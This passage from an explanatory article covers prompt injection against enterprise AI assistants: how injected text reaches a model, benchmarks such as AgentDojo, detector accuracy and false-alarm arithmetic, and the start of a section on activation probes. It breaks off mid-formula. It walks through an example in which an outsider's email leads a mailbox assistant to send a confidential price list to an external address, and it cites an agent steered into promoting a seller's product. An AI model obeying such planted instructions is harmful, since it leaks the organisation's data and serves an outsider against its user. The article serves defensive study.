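# Prompt injection in enterprise AI assistants: detecting injected instructions and training models not to leak data

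## How text in a document can make an assistant leak data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that gets a language model to follow instructions the writer has no authority to give. The problem is most serious for enterprise assistants, which are language models that a company has connected to its mail, files and tools, and that act with the permissions of the employee using them. These assistants read a lot of text from outsiders, such as incoming email, shared documents and web pages, and can also open the company's private records. If an outsider hides an instruction in an email and the assistant follows it, those records may leave the company. Security engineers call this unauthorized transfer of private data exfiltration.

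Researchers and vendors have responded in three broad ways. Some build detectors for the planted instructions. Some train the model to ignore such instructions and to judge what it may disclose to whom. Others assume that an attack will sometimes get through, and use ordinary program code to limit what the assistant can then do. Much of the disagreement between them comes from how a language model receives its input.

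### From a request to a sequence of tokens

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, has a fairly typical design. According to Microsoft's documentation, when an employee types a request, the software first searches the company's mail, chats and documents for related material and adds what it finds to the request, a step called grounding. The language model then writes a reply to the enlarged prompt. Before the employee reads the reply, according to Microsoft's training material, the software looks up further data, runs security and privacy checks, and generates commands for the program in use.

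Copilot can open only what the signed-in employee has permission to open. This stops one employee from using the assistant to read a colleague's files, but it does little against injection, because an attacker only has to write a message that the employee can read. For example, if a stranger emails the employee, the assistant can read that email too.

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and repeatedly computes a likely next token. Everything the model works with has to be in that sequence. OpenAI publishes the exact layout of this sequence for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a marker and a header that names a role, and ends with another marker. The markers are tokens with reserved numbers. The five roles are system for basic settings, developer for the application builder's rules and a description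 of each available tool, user for the request, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a tool returns.

To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, followed by a marker. The surrounding software stops generation at the marker, runs the call, and appends the result to the sequence as a new message under the tool role. It then runs the model again on the full sequence. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. When the tool is a mail search, the result can include a stranger's words, which then appear a few hundred tokens after the employee's request.

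OpenAI's layout has an intended order of authority, in which system text ranks highest and tool output lowest, but the labels that express this order are just more tokens. As Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, material of very different trustworthiness ends up in a single sequence, the same layers of the network process all of it, and no hard boundary separates instructions from data. Training can teach a model to give the labels weight, but a sentence under the tool label can still influence what the model generates next.

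In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much role labels matter in practice. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage was under. Since only the label varied, the classifier could learn only what a label does inside the model. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. For the passages containing the model's own reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation under the user label. In this conversation, the classification depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the label.

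Ye and colleagues also studied 1,000 injection attacks that tried to steal data from agents, which are models that act through tools. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the injected text least like a user's, and 70% of the time when it rated the text most like a user's. This is a correlation, but it fits the gardening result well. The classifier needs access to a model's activations, so applying the finding to closed commercial models requires some extrapolation.

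### Why escaping does not carry over

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a passage submitted to GPT-3 for translation could make the model abandon the translation and do something else. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after SQL injection, a similar-looking database problem that programmers had solved.

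SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by inserting a visitor's input, such as a user name, directly into the command text. If the input contains a quotation mark in the right place, the database treats what follows as a further command. One cure is escaping, in which the program marks each special character so that the database treats it as an ordinary one. A better cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command.

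Both defences depend on SQL's formal syntax. Only certain characters in certain positions can end a value and begin a command, so a program can find and neutralise them. English has no such characters, and any sentence can be an instruction depending on its context and reader. Willison (2022) makes this point in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, citing the programmer Glyph's remark that the database defences work by correcting syntax errors, and prompts have no formal syntax.

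People still tried to separate instructions from data. Goodside suggested passing the untrusted text as a quoted string, but within days another programmer got an injection past the quotation marks. Willison wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, until a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both slots and was still open to injection through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that a real equivalent of the parameterised query looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current models.

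Escaping has one modest use, which is to stop an outsider from forging a role label outright. The software that assembles the sequence can refuse to turn outside text into the reserved marker tokens. But the outsider's words still enter the sequence, and evidence from Ye and colleagues suggests that the words matter more than the label.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database engine distinguishes instructions from data, so a mitigation can enforce that distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C describes detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and highlighting the data as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection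 may never be eliminated in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's rules. Goodside's translation trick was a direct injection, as were the pranks that members of the public played that same month on a recruitment company's Twitter bot. In an indirect injection, the assistant retrieves content that contains such text, and the user may not know it is there. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and an applicant with no access to the tool hides a line in a CV asking for approval.

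*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection as a research subject. Until then, most work had assumed that the person prompting the model was also the attacker. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could act remotely by putting text where a model would later retrieve it or by emailing it to the victim. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also anticipated assistants that can read and send email and access personal data, which are now ordinary office products.

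Indirect injection is a bigger worry for company data than direct injection. When an assistant is limited to an employee's own permissions, an employee who types a direct injection mostly gains access to files they could already open. An outsider who plants instructions in a document the assistant reads has no access of their own, but can use the employee's access through the assistant.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. Willison uses the term only for mixing trusted and untrusted text, and treats jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into saying something forbidden, as a separate problem. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as outside text influencing an agent beyond the authority anyone gave that text. For example, a seller who is allowed to publish a product page is not thereby allowed to direct the reader's assistant. This definition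 also covers attacks that leak no data. In the paper's tests, text controlled by a seller steered GPT-5 into promoting the seller's item, and simulated users' acceptance of the item rose by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the environment.

### Three ingredients and one mailbox

An injected instruction can make an assistant leak data only if the assistant has the three capabilities that Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant without private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads no untrusted content gives outsiders no way to instruct it. If the assistant cannot send data out, an attacker might still spoil its answer but cannot collect anything from it.

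The outward channel is the ingredient people tend to overlook, because it includes much more than sending mail. A web request can carry data, and so can an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks. Vendors fixed most of them by closing the channel. A single tool can also supply several ingredients. An email tool, for example, brings in untrusted content because anyone with the address can write to it.

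Suppose a sales manager asks a mailbox assistant to summarise the day's mail. The assistant can search mail, search files and send messages. An outsider has sent the manager an email with a request for the assistant below some ordinary business text. The request is to find the company's confidential price list and send it to an outside address. The table shows the rest of the attack and where each approach could interrupt it.

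| What happens | Where a defence could act |
|---|---|
| The software assembles the developer's rules, the list of tools and the manager's request. | **Restriction:** code offers only the reading tools, since a summary needs no others. |
| The model calls the mail search, and the software fetches forty messages with the manager's permissions. | **Detection:** a separate program reads each message before it joins the sequence. |
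| The software appends the messages. The sequence now holds two requests from two different people. | **Detection:** a classifier checks the model's internal activations. **Restriction:** code records that the sequence contains an outsider's text. |
| The model generates its next tokens. Often they begin a summary. This time they form a search for the price list. | **Training:** the model has learned to treat retrieved text as material to summarise. **Detection:** a monitor flags a call that does not fit the manager's request. |
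| The software runs the search, because the manager may open the price list, and appends the list. | **Restriction:** code marks the list as confidential. |
| The model calls the mail tool with the list and the outside address. | **Training:** the model has learned that a price list does not belong with a stranger. **Restriction:** code blocks the call, because it would send confidential data out under an outsider's influence. |
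| The model writes the summary, and the manager reads it. | The list has already gone. |

No component malfunctions. The file search returns only files the manager is allowed to open, and the mail server receives a valid message from a valid account. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable", so anyone deploying one should plan for the remaining risk.

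The approaches differ in what they have to get right. A detector has to recognise the outsider's paragraph as an attack, and anybody who can write a sentence can write a new version of that paragraph. Training acts when the model produces the fatal call, with the request, the email and the price list all in view, but it acts through the same machinery that mixed them together. Restriction needs no opinion on whether an attack took place. Its difficulty is that the manager may well want the assistant to send a price list to a customer who wrote in asking for one, and from the code's point of view that looks very much like the theft. (An assistant can also disclose too much with no attacker anywhere, simply by misjudging what belongs in a message, and of the defences in the table only some would help with that.)

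### Counting successes

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on how success is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran the same jailbreak method against three models and scored the answers in different ways. The method scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers counted as successes under the first test had only translated the request. Research on prompt injection also uses attack success rate.

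An attacker with an email address can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a July 2026 comparison in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula would predict about 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attempts succeeded 31% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate would still be 3.1%, but 15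 attempts would succeed in only about 10% of scenarios. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failure. On the same test, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, which is below Sol's rate for a single attempt.

An adaptive attacker designs attacks against the particular defence in place and revises them after each failure. A company can easily stop a fixed list of known attacks, but doing so is only weak evidence that it can stop an adaptive attacker.

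The last basic measure is utility, or how well the assistant still does its legitimate work with a defence in place. Attack success rate alone is not enough, because an assistant that refuses to open email would have a rate of zero for attacks sent by email but could not help users with their email.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that many later studies use for these measurements. It simulates four settings: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), a Slack messaging team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a stored state, such as an inbox of invented messages, and the agent reads or changes these states through a total of 74 tools.

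The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 test cases, and the four settings together have 629. In each case, the benchmark puts the injection where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email. It uses a known correct solution to the user's task to make sure the agent will read the injection.

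Program code then judges the outcome by comparing the state before and after the agent runs. It checks, for example, whether a message went to the attacker's address and whether the summary contains the right appointments. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Because it uses code, AgentDojo also avoids the kind of disagreement between scoring methods that Nguyen and colleagues found.

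The benchmark reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is fully achieved, so it can miss a leak when an attack only partly succeeds. In one travel task, the attacker's goal is for the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. This attack never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, though the agent often did one of the two. An agent that sent the details but didn't book the hotel would count as having resisted the attack.

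A low attack success rate may also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and the more capable models were generally easier to attack, because weak ones often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. But in the July 2026 comparison that Schneier discusses, which used a different test, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 variant was also its most resistant. Attacks on it succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, against 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two variants. AgentDojo partly checks for incompetence by also giving the agent the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

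Debenedetti and colleagues designed the *AgentDojo* benchmark to be extended with new attacks and defences, and they acknowledge that its first attacks were simple. Their stand-in for an adaptive attacker picked the best of four fixed phrasings for each case, which raised the success rate by about ten percentage points over the strongest single phrasing. It did not study a defence and rewrite the attack in response, as a real attacker could. The first version also gave the agent only one task at a time, so it could not test whether an injection would take effect during a later request that needed the right tool.

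Researchers still use it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user and injection tasks in the current version. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports running 13 models from six providers through all four settings at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This makes the models easier to compare, but repeating an attack would mostly produce the same result, so the success rate from such a run describes a first attempt and does not estimate the chance of success within k attempts.

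## Detecting injected instructions by reading the text

The simplest way to interrupt an injection is to put a detector between the tools and the assistant's model, so that outside text is checked before the model receives it. When a mail search returns a message, for example, the detector scores it, and the surrounding software passes the message on, drops it or asks a person. Some detectors use the answering model's internal activations, but the ones described here use only the text.

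A separate detector has practical advantages. A company can put one in front of a model that it rents and cannot modify, and the same detector can protect several models. If a new style of attack appears, the security team can update the detector without changing the assistant, whereas retraining the assistant's model is slow and may change how it does other tasks. Unlike a model trained to ignore injections, a detector also logs the document, sender and time of each flag, so staff can search other mailboxes for the same text and find out that somebody is targeting them.

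A detector that only outputs a score is also a poor target because it has no access to tools or files. An attacker who fools it only gets the message through to the assistant, which would have happened without the detector.

A detector's usefulness depends on the share of injections it misses and the share of harmless items it flags (its false positive rate). Both rates vary widely with the kind of text.

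### Small trained classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an open detector with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters, both far smaller than an assistant's model. It is a classifier trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is an attack. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer text into segments and uses the highest probability. If that probability passes a threshold, 0.5 by default, the software treats the text as an injection. Microsoft offers a similar service, Prompt Shields, through its cloud. Microsoft 365 Copilot also has such a classifier, which researchers have bypassed.

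Small classifiers are fast. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, reports an average of 44 milliseconds per text for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 acting as a judge over the network. At those speeds, checking the forty messages in the sales manager's mailbox one after another would take under two seconds with Prompt Guard 2 and about two and a half minutes with GPT-5.5.

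The newest broad comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026), tested fifteen detectors on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu took the known correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and ran them with no language model and no attacker, so any flag on the results was a false alarm. Liu then planted published attacks in the same environments and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. The study covers only detectors that researchers can download, which leaves out closed services such as Prompt Shields.

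False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo and none of the 1,533 from τ-bench. ProtectAI v2, an older open classifier, flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. A task usually needs several tool calls and one flag is enough to stop it, so this classifier would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks even when no attack was under way.

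To compare detection rates, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items. The best detector, a 2026 model from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of the τ-bench injections. Liu treats these rates as upper bounds because the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would evade it more often.

Other teams tested Prompt Guard 2 on different material in 2026. Lan and colleagues pooled four benchmarks. About three quarters of the examples came from BIPIA, which plants injections in emails, tables and answers about code. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a large set of harmless prompts on security topics. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) used long documents, including whole email threads. The table gives the larger model's results wherever a study reports the two sizes separately.

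| Test material | Injections caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tool outputs (Liu) | 69.4% | 1%, set by the threshold |
| τ-bench tool outputs (Liu) | 57.9% | 1%, set by the threshold |
| BIPIA (Liu) | 10.4% | 1%, set by the threshold |
| Four pooled benchmarks (Lan and colleagues) | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| PIDS-Bench (Shire and Kim) | 36.9% | 15.2% of harmless prompts on security topics |
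| Generated email threads in LongPIBench (Liu and colleagues) | 100% | 95% |

The results vary too widely to treat any row as the model's accuracy. The last row is especially odd. Long documents give a classifier that scores segments more chances to raise a false alarm, but the larger model flagged only 0.1% of ordinary passages of 80 to 220 words. At that rate, a document would need around 3,000 passages to reach a 95% false alarm rate. The generated threads, or the way each team ran the model, probably matter more than length.

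Liu convincingly explains some of the variation by arguing that a detector works on text that has the same form as its training data. PIGuard, another open classifier, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false positive rate but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and this did not help PIGuard when the surrounding text changed. It caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs carrying attacks it had not been trained on. Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs model's training data and any of the tests, but the model's developers did train it on instructions planted in tool results.

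A good score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a company's own mail. False positive rates carry over better from one dataset to another. A detector's rank by false positive rate on AgentDojo predicted its rank on τ-bench fairly well, and a company can measure the rate on its own documents without any real attacks.

### Asking a language model to judge

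A general-purpose language model can also act as the detector. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends each tool result to a second model and asks whether it contains an injected prompt. If it does, the second model copies out the injected text. The software then finds that text in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes it, and passes the rest to the assistant. This method requires no training, and the detector improves whenever vendors improve their general models.

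Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the detector. PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of injected ones. It reduced the share of cases in which at least one of four fixed attacks succeeded from 54.53% to zero.

An injection that hijacks the assistant might also hijack a model used as the judge, which is why AgentDojo scores its results with program code. The detection results are some evidence against this, since GPT-4.1 followed the injections as an assistant but recognised them when asked to look for them. How well detection works depends on the model, though. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean results. GPT-3.5 missed 60.24% of injections. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to the request, it missed 15.74% but wrongly flagged 11.24% of clean results.

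LLM judges did worse in other tests. At a 1% false positive rate, Liu's two judges, built from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. On the pooled benchmarks, the GPT-5.5 judge that Lan and colleagues used missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless texts. The difference from PromptArmor's results is probably due in part to the benchmarks. AgentDojo's injections are all requests for an action, whereas many of BIPIA's are only requests to do a harmless unrelated task or to answer in a different form.

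The question given to the judge also affects which attacks it catches. Liu's prompt asked whether the text was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. With that prompt, one of the judges caught 61% to 69% of the attacks through code but only 1% of those that altered how the model answered. The latter matter less for data theft.

A company may also be unable to send every document to an outside vendor's model for judging. *CourtGuard* (2025) is designed for that case and uses only models that the company runs itself. One writes an argument that the text is an injection, another writes an argument that it isn't, and a third reads both and decides.

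### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a language model's susceptibility to injected instructions to test a document. The software picks a random string, the secret key, then tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and appends the document. If the model repeats the key, the software treats the document as clean. If the key is missing, something in the document has probably drawn the model away from its instruction. The attacker doesn't know the key, and the method needs no list of attack phrases.

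An ordinary model is not ideal for this, because it may resist an injection that the assistant would follow. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be more easily distracted by injections while still repeating the key when the document is clean. It sets up the training as a game between an attacker and a defender.

Call the detection model g, the assistant's model f and the key k. Let L(k, g(x)) be a loss that is small when g repeats the key after reading document x, and let L(y, f(x)) be small when the assistant gives y, the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a document that keeps both losses small, so that the detector notices nothing and the assistant obeys. The defender adjusts g to make the attacker's best result as bad as possible:

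min over g of { average over attacks of max over x [ −L(k, g(x)) − α·L(y, f(x)) ] + β · average over clean documents d of L(k, g(d)) }

The last term penalizes false alarms, and α and β set the balance between the aims. In each training round, a search procedure improves the attack text against the current detector, and then ordinary training updates the detector on the improved attacks and clean documents.

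Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected samples built from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. It had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of any attack type. Plain known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean samples and missed up to 21% of attacks. DataSentinel was weaker when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. For example, an attacker who wants a spam filter to pass a message doesn't need to give it a new instruction, so there may be nothing to draw the detection model away from the key.

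The results did not carry over well to assistants. When Shi and colleagues ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo, it flagged 0.10% of clean tool results but missed 48.78% of the injected ones. On LongPIBench, a benchmark from the same research group as DataSentinel, DataSentinel flagged 77% of clean email threads and every clean research paper, and plain known-answer detection flagged every clean document of all four types. The rule treats any missing key as an attack, but a model may also lose track of the key because thousands of words came after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that long harmless text dilutes the signal a defence relies on, or that position in the sequence matters, but they have not established which.

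### Deleting the planted passage

PromptArmor deletes the injected text it finds, and some researchers have built methods specifically for this step. PromptLocate, for example, runs after DataSentinel has flagged a document. It marks the injected span, which the software then removes so that the assistant can continue with the remaining text.

On three older benchmarks with short texts, PromptLocate brought the attack success rate to zero. On the long documents of Liu and colleagues, it reduced the rate from 97% to 45% for email threads and from 100% to 32% for CVs. PromptLocate did better than the other preventive defences in the comparison on three of the four tasks, but the remaining rates are still high for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

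Deletion can also remove too much. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested INDIRECT-PIA, a method that trains models on labelled attacks to detect and remove injections. With the open model Llama-3.1-70B, it stopped every fixed attack in a set of questions about short passages. But against one of the five attack styles, the assistant then answered only 4.03% of the questions correctly, because it had lost information the assistant needed. The attack success rate does not measure this loss.

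### Keeping what is relevant

MINE, Phan and colleagues' own method, keeps only the parts of the retrieved text that are relevant to the user's question, without trying to recognise attacks. This relies on the assumption that an injected instruction will usually be about something else.

The software first divides the text into spans of at least 50 characters, made up of whole sentences. An embedding model turns the question and each span into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. MINE then looks for the set of spans with the highest value of

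relevance − α × spread.

Relevance is −½·log(1 − s²), where s is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the average vector of the chosen spans. It is zero when s is zero and rises as s approaches 1. Spread is the average squared distance of the chosen spans from their average, so an off-topic span lowers the total even if it looks somewhat relevant by itself. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so MINE starts with equal weights for all spans, adjusts them over 20 small steps, and keeps the five highest-weighted spans for short texts or forty for long ones.

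With Llama-3.1-70B and no defence, five fixed attacks succeeded on average 70.49% of the time on the short passages, and the model answered 39.43% of questions correctly. With MINE, attacks succeeded 0.55% of the time and the model answered 91.93% of questions correctly. Keeping the spans most similar to the question, with no penalty for spread, let 7.64% of attacks through. MINE's results were nearly the same on texts averaging 4,032 words. When there was no attack, the model answered questions about these texts in 0.78 seconds, including the filtering, compared with 2.06 seconds with INDIRECT-PIA. An attacker who knew the method succeeded more often, 23.2% of the time on the long texts.

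The main experiments used factual questions with an answer in one place, which suits the method well, but much office work is different. If the sales manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, every message is relevant, and a filter that keeps forty spans would drop much of what the manager wants to know. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that splitting by sentences can work badly on code, tables and other structured data. MINE never labels a document as an attack, so it raises no false alarms to review, but it can silently leave out something the user needed.

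### Ten injections among a million documents

A false positive rate that looks small in a test can be unworkable in a company, because injections are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000,000 documents a day and 10 of them contain an injection. A detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. On average it catches 9.9 of the 10, and it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000. The probability that a flagged document really contains an injection is

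c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b)),

where b is the share of documents with injections, c the share of injections caught, and f the false positive rate. Here that is 9.9 / 5,009.9, or about 0.2%. Reviewers would find one real attack in roughly 500 flags. At a minute per flag, they would spend over 80 hours a day on it.

Improving the catch rate hardly changes this, since even a perfect detector would catch only 0.1 more injected documents a day on average. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless document in 100,000. The share of real flags also rises with the number of attacks, reaching about one in six at 1,000 injected documents a day.

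Few detectors have come near a false-alarm rate of 0.001% in published tests. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary READMEs, emails and web pages, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. PromptArmor's best result on AgentDojo, 0.07% with GPT-4o as the judge, would mean about 700. Zero false alarms in a small test is not strong evidence of a low rate. The Horizon-Labs model flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true rate of 0.5% would have about an 18% chance of doing the same.

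If the software drops flagged documents automatically, nobody has to review 5,000 flags, but even a 0.5% false alarm rate can disrupt many tasks because assistants read documents in batches. If each of the manager's forty messages has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the detector flags at least one harmless message is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Nearly one in five such mail summaries would then be incomplete, or would fail if a flag stops the task.

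### Over-defence

The 0.5% in this example is an average, and false alarms fall unevenly on a company's documents. *InjecGuard* (2024) uses the term over-defence for a particular pattern, in which a detector flags harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. Both the first Prompt Guard and ProtectAI v2 flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore", because training had taught them a shortcut from the word to the verdict. (The first Prompt Guard was odd in other ways. According to *PromptShield* (2025), which presents an academic detector unrelated to Microsoft's Prompt Shields, it labelled "hello!" as an injection.)

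*InjecGuard* introduced NotInject, a dataset of harmless sentences containing such trigger words, to measure the problem. It also changed the training to weaken the link between individual tokens and the verdict. The resulting detector is now called PIGuard.

PIGuard still over-defended in Liu's test, flagging 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. It gave the maximum attack score of 1.00 to one of them, a lightly formatted confirmation that read "Password updated." and contained no instruction.

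Shire and Kim collected 872 realistic, harmless prompts on security topics from public collections, choosing them by subject and not by whether a detector had flagged them. They then trained their own detectors on attacks and harmless text. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the 872 prompts. Many such false alarms can come from vocabulary. A simple keyword matcher caught 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the full set of harmless prompts, which included 600 that Shire and Kim had written.

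They also tried adding difficult harmless examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written themselves, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. As with PIGuard, the fix worked mainly on text resembling the new examples. A company's security team would probably get the most false alarms from such a detector, because its mail is full of warnings about phishing and injection.

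Some harmless text contains instructions for the assistant to follow. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool result that tells the agent to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. A detector that flags any instruction in retrieved text will stop the user's task at that step. To distinguish this case from an attack, a detector needs the user's request as input, but most small classifiers receive only the document.

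### Making false alarms fewer or cheaper

Defenders of detection most often reply that the threshold can be tuned so that the detector flags only the texts it scores highest. *PVDetector* (2026), for instance, sets thresholds on 100 random harmless queries to keep the false positive rate at 1% or less. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors in a paper, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish the rates that a large company needs. Even if the detector flags none of the 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a company would need to test about 300,000 harmless documents with no false alarms. A large company has that many documents, so this part of the problem is solvable.

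The harder problem is that the scores of harmless and injected texts overlap. Shire and Kim's best detector gave 32.1% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a somewhat higher threshold would not remove these mistakes. They tried every threshold and could not get the average false positive rate on the 872 public prompts below 22.6% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or more.

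Cleaning up text before screening it sometimes helps. When Liu stripped HTML and similar markup from READMEs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. But when the field names were removed from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false positive rate.

Another option is to let a fast classifier settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a slower judge. Lan and colleagues tried this with Prompt Guard 2 as the classifier and GPT-5.5 as the judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send nearly 92% of texts to the judge, so the classifier saved very little work. The system still flagged about 40% of the harmless texts. Ordinary mail should be easier, because the test material was mostly attacks and many of the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult.

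If a detector wrongly flags a sentence, deleting only that sentence does less harm than blocking the whole document, because the assistant can often still finish the task. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the agent completed 64.27% of user tasks under attack with no defence, 72.02% with PromptArmor using GPT-4.1, and 29.73% with a ProtectAI classifier. The two detectors also differ greatly in accuracy, so deletion can't explain the whole gap. But after a deletion, the assistant still reads any injected text the detector missed in the same document, whereas blocking the document would stop all of it after one correct flag.

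Screening only before risky actions probably cuts false alarms most. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent call any read-only tool and checks only the calls that send data out or change something, such as a payment or an email. It uses a fixed rule about where the values in the call came from rather than a text detector, but a detector could run on the same schedule. If one document in fifty led to such a call, the detector in the example above would screen 20,000 documents a day instead of a million, and raise about 100 false alarms instead of 5,000. It would still screen all of the ten injections that mattered, since an injection that never leads to a risky call moves no data.

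That holds only if the company's list of risky actions is complete. Ma and colleagues do not cover harm that occurs without a tool call, such as a misleading reply. A reply can also leak data through an image or a link, so the software would have to treat showing a reply that contains one as a risky action too, and first screen the documents the reply draws on.

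## Detecting injections from the model's internal states and behaviour

A text detector does not measure how a document affects the assistant's model, and this effect can vary between models. For instance, an instruction in a language that a model handles badly may have no effect on it.

The assistant's model processes the user's request and the document together. A planted instruction, however innocent its wording, can change what the assistant does only by first changing the model's computation. Some researchers look for that change in the model's internal states, while others rerun the model under altered conditions and compare its behaviour.

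### What a probe measures

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight and add a constant,

z = w·h + b,

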